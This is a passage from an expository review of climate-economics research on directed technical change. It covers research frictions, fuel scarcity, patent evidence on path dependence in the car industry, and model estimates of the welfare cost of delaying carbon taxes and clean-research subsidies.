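Nowzohour also reports that Greaker, Heggedal and Rosendahl (2018) later strengthened the case for subsidies again. They assumed that each extra scientist in a field adds less than the one before, and that a better version can replace a patented invention. When more scientists enter clean research, each invention is likely to be replaced sooner, so its inventor earns less even though society keeps the knowledge.

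In the main model, all scientists work in one sector. With diminishing returns, crowding makes them less productive, so some will choose the less crowded sector. Clean technology would then keep improving a little during a delay, and the gap between clean and dirty technology would probably widen more slowly than in the illustration, where clean technology doesn't improve at all.

### Researchers who cannot switch freely

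The main model assumes that scientists can switch from engine research to battery research immediately and do equally well there. Nowzohour doubts this because scientists' skills are partly specific to their field, and new clean firms need a lot of capital and have trouble raising it. She asks whether such frictions would only delay the transition to clean technology or prevent it.

She keeps the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, with ε = 3 and a discount rate of 0.1 percent, and adds only one assumption, that scientists who have just entered clean research succeed less often. This penalty rises with the square of the share of scientists who enter in the same five-year period, and it disappears once they have settled in. In a mild version, if all scientists moved in the same period, their chance of success would fall by 5 percent during that period.

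Nowzohour first assumes that the government doesn't know about the penalty and follows the policy that would be best without it. Even the mild version of the penalty then prevents the transition. The scientists stay in dirty research, the technology gap widens, and the carbon tax is too low to avert a disaster because the government set it expecting clean technology to improve.

This happens because the subsidy was only just high enough. In the illustration, a subsidy of 154 percent brought every scientist into clean research. With a 5 percent penalty, it would have to be about 164 percent to keep them all there. The simulated government sets the subsidy slightly too low and never raises it, even as dirty research continues for decades. Nowzohour notes that it could have paid more at no economic cost, because the subsidy does not distort anything else in the model. Her result is a strong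 argument for setting a subsidy with some margin for error, but it is weaker evidence that a real government would fail in this way, since a real government can raise a subsidy that isn't working.

She then lets the government take the penalty into account, and uses larger penalties, starting at 25 percent for a complete move. The transition is slower but succeeds. The best policy shifts research to the clean sector over 10 to 30 years instead of 5, and clean technology takes 50 to 60 years to catch up. The subsidy and the carbon tax both start higher than without the penalty but don't last much longer.

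Nowzohour finds that a large penalty justifies a gradual move only up to a point, because dirty technology keeps improving while scientists remain in it. With the slower move, people consume more for roughly the first 50 years and less after that, and environmental quality is worse. If retraining takes time, a slow start to the transition does not necessarily mean that the policy has failed.

### When fuel becomes scarce

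Fossil fuels can become expensive enough to shift research to clean technology without a policy. When Acemoglu and colleagues add an exhaustible fuel to their model, the relative profit from clean research gains a factor of c^(α₂(ε−1)), where c is the cost of extracting the fuel and α₂ is the fuel's share in the cost of the dirty input.

Suppose that this share is 20 percent and ε is 3. If the extraction cost doubles, the factor rises by 2^0.4, or 1.32. Clean research that earned 40 cents for every dollar of dirty research would then earn 53 cents, and scientists would still choose dirty research. With technology unchanged, the extraction cost would have to rise about tenfold before they switched. When the inputs are substitutes, scarcity redirects all research in the long run, and it also prevents a disaster if the environment starts in good enough condition. But this may take far longer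 than a government would want to wait.

So far, the fuel's price has covered only the cost of extraction. If companies own the fuel, they can also keep it in the ground and sell it later, so its price includes a premium that rises at the rate of interest. Research then switches to clean technology only if the price rises quickly enough compared with the productivity of dirty technology. Acemoglu and colleagues give a condition that guarantees the switch, but with the numbers above, it requires a discount rate of about 9 percent a year, far above the rates in their numerical example. A society that cares less about the future is more likely to switch without a policy, because its interest rate is higher and fuel prices rise faster.

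Scarcity has the opposite effect when the clean and dirty inputs are complements. In the 2009 working paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues show that more expensive fuel attracts research to the dirty sector in this case, because buyers still need the dirty input. Growth requires extracting more and more fuel, so it ends when the fuel runs out.

Scarcity also does not always make an early switch more attractive to a government choosing the best date. In the working paper's simulations with a discount rate of 1.5 percent, scarcity postpones the best date by 15 years when ε is 3, but brings it forward to an immediate switch when ε is 5. Expensive fuel makes dirty growth less worthwhile, but it also reduces emissions, which leaves more time to switch.

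### When only some countries act

The 2009 version also divides the world into a technologically advanced North and a South that copies the North's machines. Scientists in the South choose whether to imitate clean or dirty machines, and if they succeed, their machines match the North's current quality. The North taxes carbon and subsidises clean research, while the South has no climate policy.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that the North's policy can be enough to prevent a global disaster. The inputs must be strong substitutes, the environment must start in good enough condition, and the two regions must not trade. As the North improves its clean machines and stops improving its dirty ones, the clean machines become more worth copying. The relative profit from clean imitation in the South, if both kinds are equally hard to copy, is

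(Ac/Ad in the South)^(k−1) × (Ac/Ad in the North)

With ε = 3, k − 1 is 1/3. If the South's clean machines are half as productive as its dirty ones, the first term is 0.79. The South's scientists will therefore go on copying dirty machines until the North's clean machines are more than 26 percent better than the North's dirty ones, and then switch to clean ones. In the illustration, the switch happens about 12 years after the North reaches parity, so it comes later if the North starts later.

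The result gives rich countries a reason to act even if no others follow at first. The best global policy in the working paper still includes carbon taxes in both regions, so the result does not mean that rich countries should act alone. The result assumes that the South can copy the North's machines and that patents don't prevent this. The published 2012 article omits the two-country analysis and leaves a multi-country model to future research.

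Free trade can undo the result. If the North taxes dirty production and the South doesn't, the South gains an advantage in making dirty goods and can export them. The South specialises in dirty production when

(1 + carbon tax)^(1/(1−α)) × (Ac/Ad in the North) > (Ac/Ad in the South)

With α = 1/3 and a carbon tax of 20 percent, the first term is 1.2^1.5, or 1.31. Two regions with identical technology would therefore specialize, with the South making the dirty goods. The North's clean research subsidy reinforces this specialization, because it raises Ac/Ad in the North. In an example by Acemoglu and colleagues, a Northern policy prevents a disaster if the two regions don't trade, but fails to do so once they trade freely.

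## Do patents show that firms keep innovating where they already know most?

Acemoglu and colleagues' model predicts that when clean and dirty technology are good substitutes, research goes to whichever is already more advanced. Economists have tested this mostly with patents, because patent records list the owner, the inventors and the technical class of each invention. The most direct test is of the world car industry. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) finds that firms there tend to keep patenting where they have patented before. It is harder to tell whether past research causes this or whether some firms were always better suited to one technology.

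### Sorting car patents

Aghion and colleagues used a European Patent Office database that covers 80 patent offices. They counted an invention only if its owner had patented it in Europe, Japan and the United States. This rule removes most low-value patents and avoids double counting when offices grant different numbers of patents for the same invention. The remaining sample had 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty inventions from 1978 to 2005, owned by 2,427 companies and 996 individuals.

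Patent offices give every invention a code, and these codes determined which patents counted as clean and which as dirty. The clean codes include B60K 6, for hybrid propulsion, and H01M 8, for fuel cells. One clean patent is Yamaha's power supply system for an electric vehicle, first filed in Japan in 1998. The dirty patents come from the F02 group, which covers combustion engines and their parts, such as cylinders, pistons and starters.

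Some patents are for technologies that make engines less polluting, such as electronic fuel injection, which reduces how much fuel they waste. Aghion and colleagues call these patents grey. They count them as dirty in their main results and also analyse them separately.

In the 1980s, firms filed about 10 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones. Clean patenting grew by an average of 23 percent a year after 1995, and by 2005 there were 60 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones. The industry as a whole was therefore moving towards the field it knew less about. Path dependence may still have existed, but other forces may have outweighed it, so industry totals can't reveal it. Aghion and colleagues instead compare firms with different histories.

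### The regression

A jump in the world oil price affects every carmaker at once, so its effect is hard to separate from those of other events in the same year. But countries change their fuel taxes at different times, and carmakers depend on different markets. Aghion and colleagues therefore gave each firm its own fuel price, an average of national petrol and diesel prices weighted by where the firm had taken out patents between 1965 and 1985. A firm with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany gets a weight of two-thirds on American prices and one-third on German ones, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. With those weights, a 9 percent rise in the German price alone raises the firm's fuel price by about 3 percent.

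The weights rest on the idea that firms seek patents where they expect to sell. For five large carmakers, Aghion and colleagues compared the weights with actual sales and found a generally close match, although Germany accounted for a much larger share of Volkswagen's patents than of its sales. The weights are based on patents from before 1986 and the regression covers 1986 to 2005, so inventions from the regression period could not have influenced the weights.

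A firm's knowledge stock in each field is this year's patents plus 80 percent of last year's stock. Aghion and colleagues measured knowledge spillovers by adding up other firms' stocks in the countries where the firm's inventors work. Toyota's laboratories in the United States, for example, expose it to American research.

The regression explains a firm's clean patents in one year by the previous year's fuel price and stocks:

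clean patents = firm effect × exp(β₁ × ln(fuel price) + β₂ × ln(own clean stock) + β₃ × ln(own dirty stock) + β₄ × ln(clean spillovers) + β₅ × ln(dirty spillovers) + controls)

The controls include income per person and a separate term for each year, which accounts for anything that affected all firms at once. The firm effect is a constant for each firm that represents whatever permanently suits it to clean research. Dirty patents have a matching equation. Each β is roughly the percentage change in patents that goes with a 1 percent change in its variable. The table gives the main estimates.

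| | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price, including tax | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Firm's own clean stock | 0.31 | 0.00 |
| Firm's own dirty stock | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Clean spillovers | 0.27 | −0.09 |
| Dirty spillovers | −0.17 | 0.15 |

A firm that faces a 10 percent higher fuel price files about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones. The estimate for clean patents is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 17 percent. Fuel taxes alone have a smaller effect, and a 10 percent higher tax leads to about 4 percent more clean patents and 2.3 percent fewer dirty ones.

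Aghion and colleagues find that high electricity prices go with fewer clean patents, which makes sense if clean research depends on the running cost of electric cars. This is evidence against another explanation, that worry about the climate both raises fuel prices and drives clean research by itself. In that case, high electricity prices should go with more clean patents too.

The estimates for a firm's own stocks are the evidence for path dependence. If a firm's dirty stock doubles, it files 47 percent more dirty patents but only 10 percent more clean ones. If its clean stock doubles, it files 24 percent more clean patents and no more dirty ones. Past engine research therefore increases clean research a little, perhaps because some knowledge carries over, but it increases further engine research more.

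Public research subsidies, however, had no detectable effect on clean patents. They were associated with more grey patents, which Aghion and colleagues say is because most of the subsidies were for energy efficiency. The model's main remedy is a subsidy for clean research, but these data give no direct evidence that such a subsidy works.

### Past research or lasting suitability

Suppose two companies file battery patents at constant rates set by the engineers who founded them, one at ten a year and the other at one. After five years, the first company has ten times as many past patents and still files ten times as many new ones. From a simple comparison, we would conclude that past research strongly encourages new research, even though it had no effect. In that case, a subsidy that pushed the second company to do more battery research would have no lasting effect. The regression includes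 a firm effect to remove such permanent differences, but the result depends heavily on how that effect is estimated.

One common method in effect compares each firm with its own average over the whole period. This gives biased results if path dependence is real, because a firm's patents in 1990 then influence its patents in 2000, and both are part of the average. Another method uses a firm's average patenting before 1986 to measure how suited it is to clean research. That avoids this problem, but firms filed few clean patents before 1986, so the average is a poor measure. Aghion and colleagues prefer a third method, which infers each firm's suitability from its later patents and estimates it together with the main equation.

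The table compares the three methods with the same controls. The last column, calculated from their estimates, shows how much the number of dirty patents per clean patent would rise if every firm's dirty stock doubled, counting both firms' own stocks and spillovers.

| Source of the firm effect | Own clean stock on clean patents | Own dirty stock on dirty patents | Rise in dirty patents per clean patent |
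|---|---|---|---|
| Later patents (preferred) | 0.29 | 0.54 | 63% |
| Firm's own average | 0.43 | 0.65 | 129% |
| Patents before 1986 | 0.88 | 1.07 | 174% |

With all three methods, firms that have more past patents in a field tend to file more new ones there. But the estimate for clean research is three times as high with the pre-1986 averages as with the preferred method. Aghion and colleagues suspect that the averages do not remove all the permanent differences between firms, which would make past research look more important than it is.

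The last column matters for the theory because, to keep a doubled lead in patents, firms must file twice as many dirty patents per clean one, a rise of 100 percent. With the preferred estimates, the rise is only 63 percent, so a dirty lead would last a long time but slowly shrink. With the other two methods, it would keep growing, as in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. The spillover estimates behind the 129 percent figure are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Whether a dirty lead grows or fades on its own depends on the choice of statistical method, and the data don't fully settle that choice, though the preferred method best tracks the actual patents of 1986 to 2005.

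None of the three methods accounts for changes over time in how well suited a firm is to clean innovation. If a carmaker decides in 1995 to develop hybrids and hires engineers for the next ten years, its stock of clean patents and its new clean patents will rise together, even if the early patents contribute nothing to the later ones. A firm effect can't remove this, because it captures only what stays constant about a firm, and this firm changed in 1995.

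The evidence for spillovers is weaker than the evidence for a firm's own history. Aghion and colleagues also ran a simpler linear regression on the difference between a firm's clean and dirty patenting. The firm's own stock of past patents still mattered, including when they controlled for anything that affected all firms in its home country in a given year. The spillovers no longer had a detectable effect.

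### A 40 percent rise in fuel prices

Aghion and colleagues used their preferred estimates to project patenting from 2005 to 2030. Each year's predicted patents added to the knowledge stocks, which then influenced the next year's patents. With fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, the clean stock did not overtake the dirty one until well after 2030. A permanent 40 percent rise in fuel prices worldwide, for example through a carbon tax, brought the date forward to 2020. With a 10 percent rise, the date was still after 2030.

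A higher tax could slow economic growth, and in the estimates, income growth favours clean patents. If annual growth were a quarter of a percentage point lower, clean knowledge would overtake dirty in 2022 instead of 2020. Growth would have to be a full percentage point lower to push the date beyond 2030.

To see how much path dependence matters, Aghion and colleagues ran the projection again with all knowledge stocks frozen at their 2005 levels. Without a tax, the gap between clean and dirty was narrower than before, because the larger dirty stock no longer led to more dirty research. But the 40 percent price rise had much less effect, because new clean patents no longer led to others. They conclude that policy should be stronger at first and could be relaxed later, much as the theory implies.

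Aghion and colleagues call the projections a rough exploration rather than a forecast, and the year 2020 needs especially careful interpretation. Their patent stocks lose 20 percent of their value every year, so a ten-year-old patent counts for 11 percent as much as a new one. This measure therefore excludes most of the century of engine research that our engineer could draw on, whereas the theoretical model never loses old knowledge. As a result, the clean stock can overtake the dirty stock on this measure while electric cars are still worse or more expensive than petrol cars.

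### Energy prices and carbon markets

Before the car study, Popp's *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002) used American patents from 1970 to 1994 to test whether energy prices affect research. It found that higher energy prices and better existing knowledge both increase energy-saving innovation. Popp measured the quality of knowledge by how often later patents cited earlier ones. Aghion and colleagues point out that because his data describe whole technologies rather than firms, other economic changes of the 1970s and 1980s could have affected both prices and patents.

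The working paper of the same title, Popp (1999), covers 22 technologies, from solar energy to the reuse of industrial waste heat. In most of them, patenting peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes at least part of this early fall to diminishing returns, as good ideas became harder to find. His later paper *They Don't Invent Them Like They Used To* again found diminishing returns in energy research, both over time and within a single year. A larger stock of knowledge gives researchers more to build on, but fewer easy ideas may be left. This second effect makes an advanced field less attractive, so it works against path dependence.

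Ley, Stucki and Woerter studied industries in 18 rich countries over 30 years. They found that when average energy prices over the previous five years were 10 percent higher, there were 3.4 percent more green patents, and the ratio of green to other patents was 4.8 percent higher. Green patenting responded less to prices than in the car study, but in the same direction.

*Environmental policy and directed technological change* (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) examines an actual carbon price. Since 2005, the European Union's carbon market has required large power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Smaller plants are exempt, even if a large company owns them. Calel and Dechezleprêtre could therefore match regulated firms with unregulated ones that had similar resources and patent histories, and compare how their patenting changed after 2005.

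In its first five years, the carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by 36 percent among 3,428 matched firms, or by 9 percent across all roughly 5,500 regulated firms. But the regulated firms hold few of Europe's patents, so the market accounted for only about 2 percent of the surge in low-carbon patenting after 2005. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also looked at 12,000 firms that probably sold technology to the regulated firms or bought it from them, and found no compelling evidence that these firms changed their patenting.

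The small total effect is not surprising, because the carbon price averaged only about 10 euros a tonne. Calel and Dechezleprêtre calculate that this would have raised industrial energy prices by about 5 percent even if firms had passed on the whole cost. Based on Popp's estimates, that would increase the share of energy-saving patents by less than 2 percent.

This is better evidence than the car study that a carbon price causes clean research, because the rules placed otherwise similar firms on different sides of a threshold. It is less useful for judging path dependence. Testing that would require checking whether the regulated firms kept filing more clean patents than their matches after the carbon price fell.

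*Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies* (Rozendaal and Vollebergh, 2025), a more recent study of the car industry, supports the finding that policy affects clean research, but not the finding that it affects dirty research. It applies the patent classes of Aghion and colleagues to the years 2000 to 2016 and adds emission standards for new cars. It measures a standard's strictness by the yearly emissions cut the average manufacturer needs to meet the next target on time. If the average car emits 160 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and the limit will be 130 grams in five years, the required cut is 6 grams per kilometre each year.

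Strict standards led firms to file more patents for electric and hydrogen vehicles, and fuel taxes also encouraged clean patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh found no evidence that either policy reduced dirty patenting, although higher pre-tax fuel prices did. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found that the European carbon market slightly increased patenting in other technologies.

The theoretical model has a fixed number of scientists, so every scientist who joins clean research leaves dirty research. If policy instead adds clean research while dirty research continues, clean technology takes longer to catch up. In the earlier illustration, clean technology improved by 2 percent a year and closed a twofold gap in 35 years because dirty technology stood still. If dirty technology kept improving by 1 percent a year, closing the gap would take about 70 years.

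### How far knowledge crosses between fields

Path dependence is weaker when clean researchers can build on dirty research. Patent citations give some indication of how much they do, because a patent has to list the earlier patents it relates to. Aghion and colleagues report that the citations in their car data are consistent with much stronger spillovers within clean or dirty technology than between them. This supports the model's assumption that each sector builds mainly on its own research. However, the estimate of 0.14 for the effect of a firm's dirty stock on its clean patents suggests that the separation isn't complete.

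In *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies*, Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen counted how often later patents cite clean and dirty ones, and found that clean patents receive 43 percent more citations on average in energy production, cars, fuel and lighting. They say this is because clean inventions have more general uses and are radically new, while dirty inventions tend to be small improvements on existing technology.

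The higher citation counts of clean patents suggest that clean inventors collect a smaller share of the value they create, which strengthens the case for subsidising them. But these counts cover only the citations that clean patents receive, so they don't show how much clean inventors rely on dirty knowledge. The citation advantage may also shrink as clean technology matures, since part of it comes from the technology being new.

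### What patents leave out

Companies don't patent everything they know. Popp notes that in some industries secrecy protects an invention better, because a patent reveals the idea to competitors. Patent data are fairly well suited to studying cars. Aghion and colleagues cite a survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories in which the car industry was one of the three that rated patents most effective against imitation. But patents leave out much of what made engine research attractive to our engineer, such as experienced colleagues and the results of failed tests.

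A firm's patenting habits can also distort the measure. A carmaker with many engine patents probably has lawyers who specialise in them and a portfolio to defend, so it may patent small engine improvements that a newcomer would not bother with. Its past patents would then lead to more new patents but not to more research.

Patents vary enormously in value, and most are worth very little. Counting only inventions patented in all three major offices helps exclude low-value patents, and Aghion and colleagues got similar results when they gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. But a frequently cited patent may still do nothing to make a car cheaper or cleaner. Between 1980 and 2004, much of the progress in engines went into power, and the horsepower of passenger cars rose by 80 percent while their fuel efficiency rose by only 6.5 percent.

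Popp (1998) compared patents with energy use in 13 energy-intensive industries and estimated that the median new patent eventually saved energy worth nearly $9 million in present value. Aghion and colleagues have no comparable figure for car patents, so they can't say whether a clean patent narrows the technology gap by as much as a dirty patent widens it. Their data would also miss a battery maker that halved its costs through better manufacturing without patenting anything.

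## How large is the cost of delay in the models?

To estimate how much a government loses by starting late, economists simulate an economy twice, once with the best policy from the start and once with the best policy after a delay. They express the difference as a welfare cost, which is the permanent percentage cut in consumption that would be as bad as the delay. In one model, a ten-year delay has a welfare cost of 0.04 to 8.5 percent. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, that is a loss of $20 to $4,250 every year.

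### The 2012 estimates

Both figures come from Acemoglu and colleagues' 2012 model of clean and dirty technology. During the delay, the government has no carbon tax and no subsidy for clean research. It then follows the best policy available. The table gives all their results.

| Delay | ε = 10, ρ = 0.1% | ε = 10, ρ = 1.5% | ε = 3, ρ = 0.1% | ε = 3, ρ = 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
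| 20 years | 13.37% | 0.73% | 3.88% | 0.10% |
| 30 years | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |

The discount rate, ρ, makes the biggest difference, because the losses from delay come late. Welfare 100 years from now counts for 90 percent as much as welfare today at Stern's preferred rate of 0.1 percent, but only 23 percent as much at Nordhaus's 1.5 percent.

The cost of delay is also higher when clean and dirty inputs are closer substitutes. While the government waits, researchers keep improving dirty machines. If ε is 3, buyers keep using some of those machines long after the switch, so the improvements remain useful. If ε is 10, buyers abandon dirty machines soon after clean ones catch up, and the improvements lose most of their value. In the earlier illustration, the economy that waits ten years stays ahead in output until year 45, but with ε at 10 it would stay ahead only until about year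 20.

The 0.04 percent cost comes from the missing carbon tax and doesn't measure the cost of postponing clean research. With ε at 3 and ρ at 1.5 percent, the best policy would not redirect research until about year 50, so a delay of 10, 20 or 30 years doesn't change what scientists work on in the meantime. That policy, which is the baseline for calculating the cost of delay, also lets the temperature rise for about 300 years, to a peak fairly close to the 6°C disaster level.

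The costs aren't proportional to the length of the delay either. With ε at 10 and ρ at 1.5 percent, the first ten years cost 0.69 percent and the next twenty add only 0.10 percentage points. Dividing one of these figures by the number of years would therefore give a misleading yearly cost of delay.

### Climate damage and the technology gap

Delay adds warming and widens the technology gap. Acemoglu and colleagues report only the combined cost, but their assumptions about climate damage give some idea of how much comes from each. They matched the damage to Nordhaus's estimates for warming of up to 3°C and assumed it would be total at 6°C. Their formula implies that a year at 2°C is as bad as losing 1 percent of that year's consumption. The loss is 2.7 percent at 3°C and 13 percent at 5°C.

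When ε is 10, temperature rises only slightly under the best policy and returns to its preindustrial level after about 90 years. Most of the 8.5 percent cost of a ten-year delay probably comes from the delay's effect on technology, because climate damage alone could cost that much only if the delay added a great deal of warming.

The illustration gives a rough check on the published results. If people value consumption as they do in the 2012 model and the discount rate is 0.1 percent, waiting ten years costs about 9 percent of consumption when ε is 10 and about 3 percent when ε is 3. These figures are close to the published 8.50 and 2.30 percent, even though the illustration leaves out climate damage.

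At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, the illustration is a poor guide to the published table. When ε is 10, it gives a cost of about 5 percent, against the table's 0.69 percent, so it can't be used to separate the effects of technology and climate in the published figures. When ε is 3, it gives a gain of about 1 percent from waiting, because 45 years of higher output outweigh the later losses. A wider technology gap is therefore not always a reason to act early. If people discount the future heavily enough, the case for it has to rest on climate damage.

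The two costs are also linked. Climate damage is why the economy in the illustration has to switch away from dirty production, and the technology gap affects how expensive the switch is. If dirty production did no harm, the economy would do best never to switch, and the gap would not matter.

### An estimated model of American energy firms

In *Transition to Clean Technology* (2016), Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues built a more detailed model and estimated much of it from company data. Their model economy makes many products, each of which can be made with a clean or a dirty technology. Each technology improves separately, in steps that each raise productivity by 6.3 percent. Each product is made entirely with whichever technology is cheaper after tax.

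A successful researcher usually moves her technology up one rung. In 4 percent of cases she makes a breakthrough, which puts her technology one rung above the better of the two, however far behind it was. If dirty technology is 20 rungs ahead, it is 3.4 times as productive as clean technology. Clean research would then need either one breakthrough or 21 ordinary successes to overtake it.

Breakthroughs limit the harm from delay, because a wider gap between clean and dirty technology doesn't make them less likely once people are doing clean research. But they are rare, and an ordinary clean improvement earns nothing while the dirty version of the product is still cheaper. Without any policy, clean research in the model quickly falls to zero and temperatures rise by another 11°C over 200 years.

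The data cover 1,576 innovative firms from 1975 to 2004. These firms held about 70 percent of industrial patents in the American energy sector. Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues combined the firms' patents with census records and a survey of research spending. They estimated from the patents that clean technology started ahead in 9 percent of products, while dirty technology led by at least 20 rungs in 11 percent.

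The breakthrough rate is less certain. They could not observe races between clean and dirty technologies in the patent data, so they used citations instead. They found that 4.2 percent of new patents were cited more often, within three years, than 90 percent of patents that were five to ten years old, and they rounded this to 4 percent. However, a patent can be cited often without moving a clean technology ahead of a dirty one.

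The company data also don't measure climate damage. Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues took their damage estimates from earlier work and chose a discount rate of 1 percent. In their baseline, every additional 100 billion tonnes of carbon in the air reduces output by about 0.5 percent, so doubling the preindustrial amount reduces it by about 3 percent. There is no threshold beyond which the damage suddenly gets worse.

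With these assumptions, delaying the best policy by 50 years costs 1.7 percent of consumption. If climate damage is five times as high, so that doubling atmospheric carbon reduces output by about 14 percent, the same delay costs about 12.5 percent.

### Why a late government may do less

In the baseline, the best policy after a 50-year delay is less aggressive than if the government had started on time, even though there is more carbon in the air. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that clean technology is further behind by then, which makes a rapid switch undesirable.

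A carbon tax moves a product from dirty to clean technology only when the tax exceeds the dirty technology's lead. If that lead is 5 rungs, a tax of 36 percent is enough, leaving fuel costs aside. Established firms in the model make about 0.24 innovations per product each year. If all of these went into dirty technology for 50 years, the lead would grow by 12 rungs to 17, and the necessary tax would rise to 183 percent.

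A government could set such a tax, but people would then have to use much less productive technology. In the baseline, the tax wouldn't prevent enough climate damage to justify that loss. The best policy after the delay therefore spreads the switch over about 300 years. With immediate action, fewer than 1 percent of products still use dirty technology after 100 years.

A wider gap between dirty and clean technology doesn't necessarily justify a stronger policy, because it also makes each step of the switch to clean technology more expensive. The welfare cost of delay is modest partly because people consume more during the early decades.

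A government that starts 50 years late in this model accepts a slower switch and the emissions that come with it, so 1.7 percent also isn't the additional cost of reaching the same climate target. If the government had to keep to a fixed temperature limit, the cost would be at least 1.7 percent and probably more, since the model already lets it choose the best policy for welfare.

When damage is five times as high, the result reverses, and the best policy after a delay is more aggressive than the baseline policy. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline damage may be too low and that climate thresholds are likely. So whether a late policy should be gentle or forceful depends mostly on the model's damage assumptions, which their company data can't inform.

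The 1.7 percent figure also depends on the best policy eventually arriving. In another simulation, the whole world permanently keeps the American policy in place when the paper was written, with no carbon tax and support for clean research equivalent to a 43 percent subsidy. This is too little to redirect research, and the welfare cost is close to 100 percent whatever the discount rate. Adding a carbon tax of 23 percent reduces the welfare cost to 1.2 percent. In this model, waiting 50 years for the best policy reduces welfare far less than keeping an inadequate policy forever.

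### When fields share knowledge

In the models so far, clean technology makes little or no progress during a delay. Fried's *Climate Policy and Innovation* (2018) lets ideas spread between green energy, fossil energy and the rest of the economy, and a field that is behind benefits more. With the main settings in the 2016 draft, a field half as advanced as the average improves 1.4 times as fast as an average field with equally productive research staff.

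These spillovers keep some research going in both kinds of energy. Before the carbon tax in Fried's simulation, green technology stays at about 40 percent of the level of fossil technology, so waiting would not widen the gap. A ten-year delay would still postpone the switch, but by about ten years, compared with the twenty-year postponement of parity in our illustration. Fried argues for strong spillovers because green research already made up more than half of American spending on energy research in the early 1970s. It is hard to explain this with a model in which all energy research goes to one side. (Green research here includes nuclear power and energy efficiency.)

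Fried shows what research can contribute before a deadline, but doesn't simulate a delay. The target is a 30 percent cut in American emissions by 2030, with a carbon tax that starts between 2016 and 2020. If research can respond to the tax, the tax has to be $24.50 per ton of carbon dioxide, 19.2 percent less than the $30.30 needed if it can't. By 2030, the tax has raised green research by 53 percent and reduced fossil research by about 60 percent.

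The saving is smaller when the deadline is closer, because the government then has to rely more on moving workers and machines than on better technology. So a country that starts late but keeps its original deadline would need a higher tax, both because it has less time to cut emissions and because research has less time to improve technology.

For a modest target like this one, however, the response of research has little effect on welfare. The policy costs 0.5 percent of consumption when research responds and 0.6 percent when it doesn't, not counting the benefits to the climate. The response allows a noticeably lower tax, but moving researchers into green energy also slows growth for a while.

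### When equipment lasts for decades

In the 2012 model, producers use a better machine as soon as someone invents it. Samy Soliman (2026), in *Capital Replacement and the Demand for Clean Technology*, argues that models of this kind drastically overstate how fast technology spreads. In Soliman's model, a machine needs the same amount of energy per unit of capacity for its whole life, so a more efficient design saves energy only when firms replace their old machines.

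Soliman simulates a permanent rise in energy prices by a factor of 2.5. In industries with durable equipment, average energy efficiency takes 25 years to get halfway to its new level. Total energy use over those 25 years is 7.7 percent higher than in a version where half of the equipment wears out every five years.

Slow replacement also discourages research, because inventors sell fewer new machines. Soliman compared American industries after the energy price rises that began in 1973 and after 2000. The share of green patents rose by 31 percent more in industries with shorter-lived equipment than in those with longer-lived equipment.

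Emissions therefore respond slowly to a carbon tax. To match the cut that a standard model achieves in 25 years, the tax in Soliman's model has to be nearly four times as high, at around $600 per ton. This is a strong reason not to expect a quick recovery after a late start. But Soliman doesn't calculate the welfare cost of delay, and it isn't necessarily higher than in the other models, because slow replacement also makes an immediate policy less effective.

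### The estimates compared

The table leaves out Fried and Soliman, who do not simulate a delay. The rows for the illustration count only the effect of technology on output, while the others include climate damage.

| Model | Delay | Discount rate | Welfare cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, 2012 model, ε = 10 | 10 to 30 years | 0.1% | 8.50% to 16.49% |
| 2012 model, ε = 10 | 10 to 30 years | 1.5% | 0.69% to 0.79% |
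| 2012 model, ε = 3 | 10 to 30 years | 0.1% | 2.30% to 5.52% |
| 2012 model, ε = 3 | 10 to 30 years | 1.5% | 0.04% to 0.20% |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, 2016 model, baseline damage | 50 years | 1% | 1.7% |
| 2016 model, five times the damage | 50 years | 1% | about 12.5% |
| Illustration, ε = 10, no climate damage | 10 years | 0.1% | about 9% |
| Illustration, ε = 10, no climate damage | 10 years | 1.5% | about 5% |
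| Illustration, ε = 3, no climate damage | 10 years | 0.1% | about 3% |
| Illustration, ε = 3, no climate damage | 10 years | 1.5% | gain of about 1% |

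## Does the argument call for early emission cuts or for early research?

In the delay estimates, the government postpones both its carbon tax and its research subsidy, so the estimates don't show which of the two is urgent. A government could fund ten years of battery research and leave petrol cars alone in the meantime, or it could replace petrol cars with today's electric ones and fund no research. Which kind of early action is worth more depends largely on how clean technology gets cheaper.

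### Research now, cuts later

Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, asked how a government should spread its emission cuts over time if its own policy makes later cuts cheaper. In their model, as restated in Schwoon and Tol's *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change*, the government must keep the carbon in the air below a ceiling from a certain date, at the lowest total cost. The cost of cutting one more tonne rises with the amount cut that year and falls as knowledge grows. The best carbon tax equals this cost. Until the ceiling date, the tax rises every year by the discount rate plus the rate at which natural processes remove carbon from the air.

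Because the tax's yearly rise is fixed, cheaper cuts in the future lower the tax in every year, including this year. Research can't lower the cost of today's cuts, which depend on existing knowledge. With a lower tax and the same costs, the best level of cuts today is also lower.

Suppose a country has to cut emissions by 250 million tonnes over five decades. In each decade, the first tonne costs nothing to cut, and the cost of cutting one more tonne rises by $1 with every million tonnes cut. If we ignore discounting and natural absorption, and technology doesn't change, the cheapest plan is to cut 50 million tonnes in each decade, for a total of $6.25 billion.

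If research in the first decade halves the cost of all later cuts, the country should cut only 28 million tonnes in that decade and 56 million in each later one. The cuts then cost about $3.5 billion, so the research is worthwhile if it costs less than the $2.8 billion it saves. The research has to happen in the first decade, even though most of the cuts come later.

### When costs fall only through use

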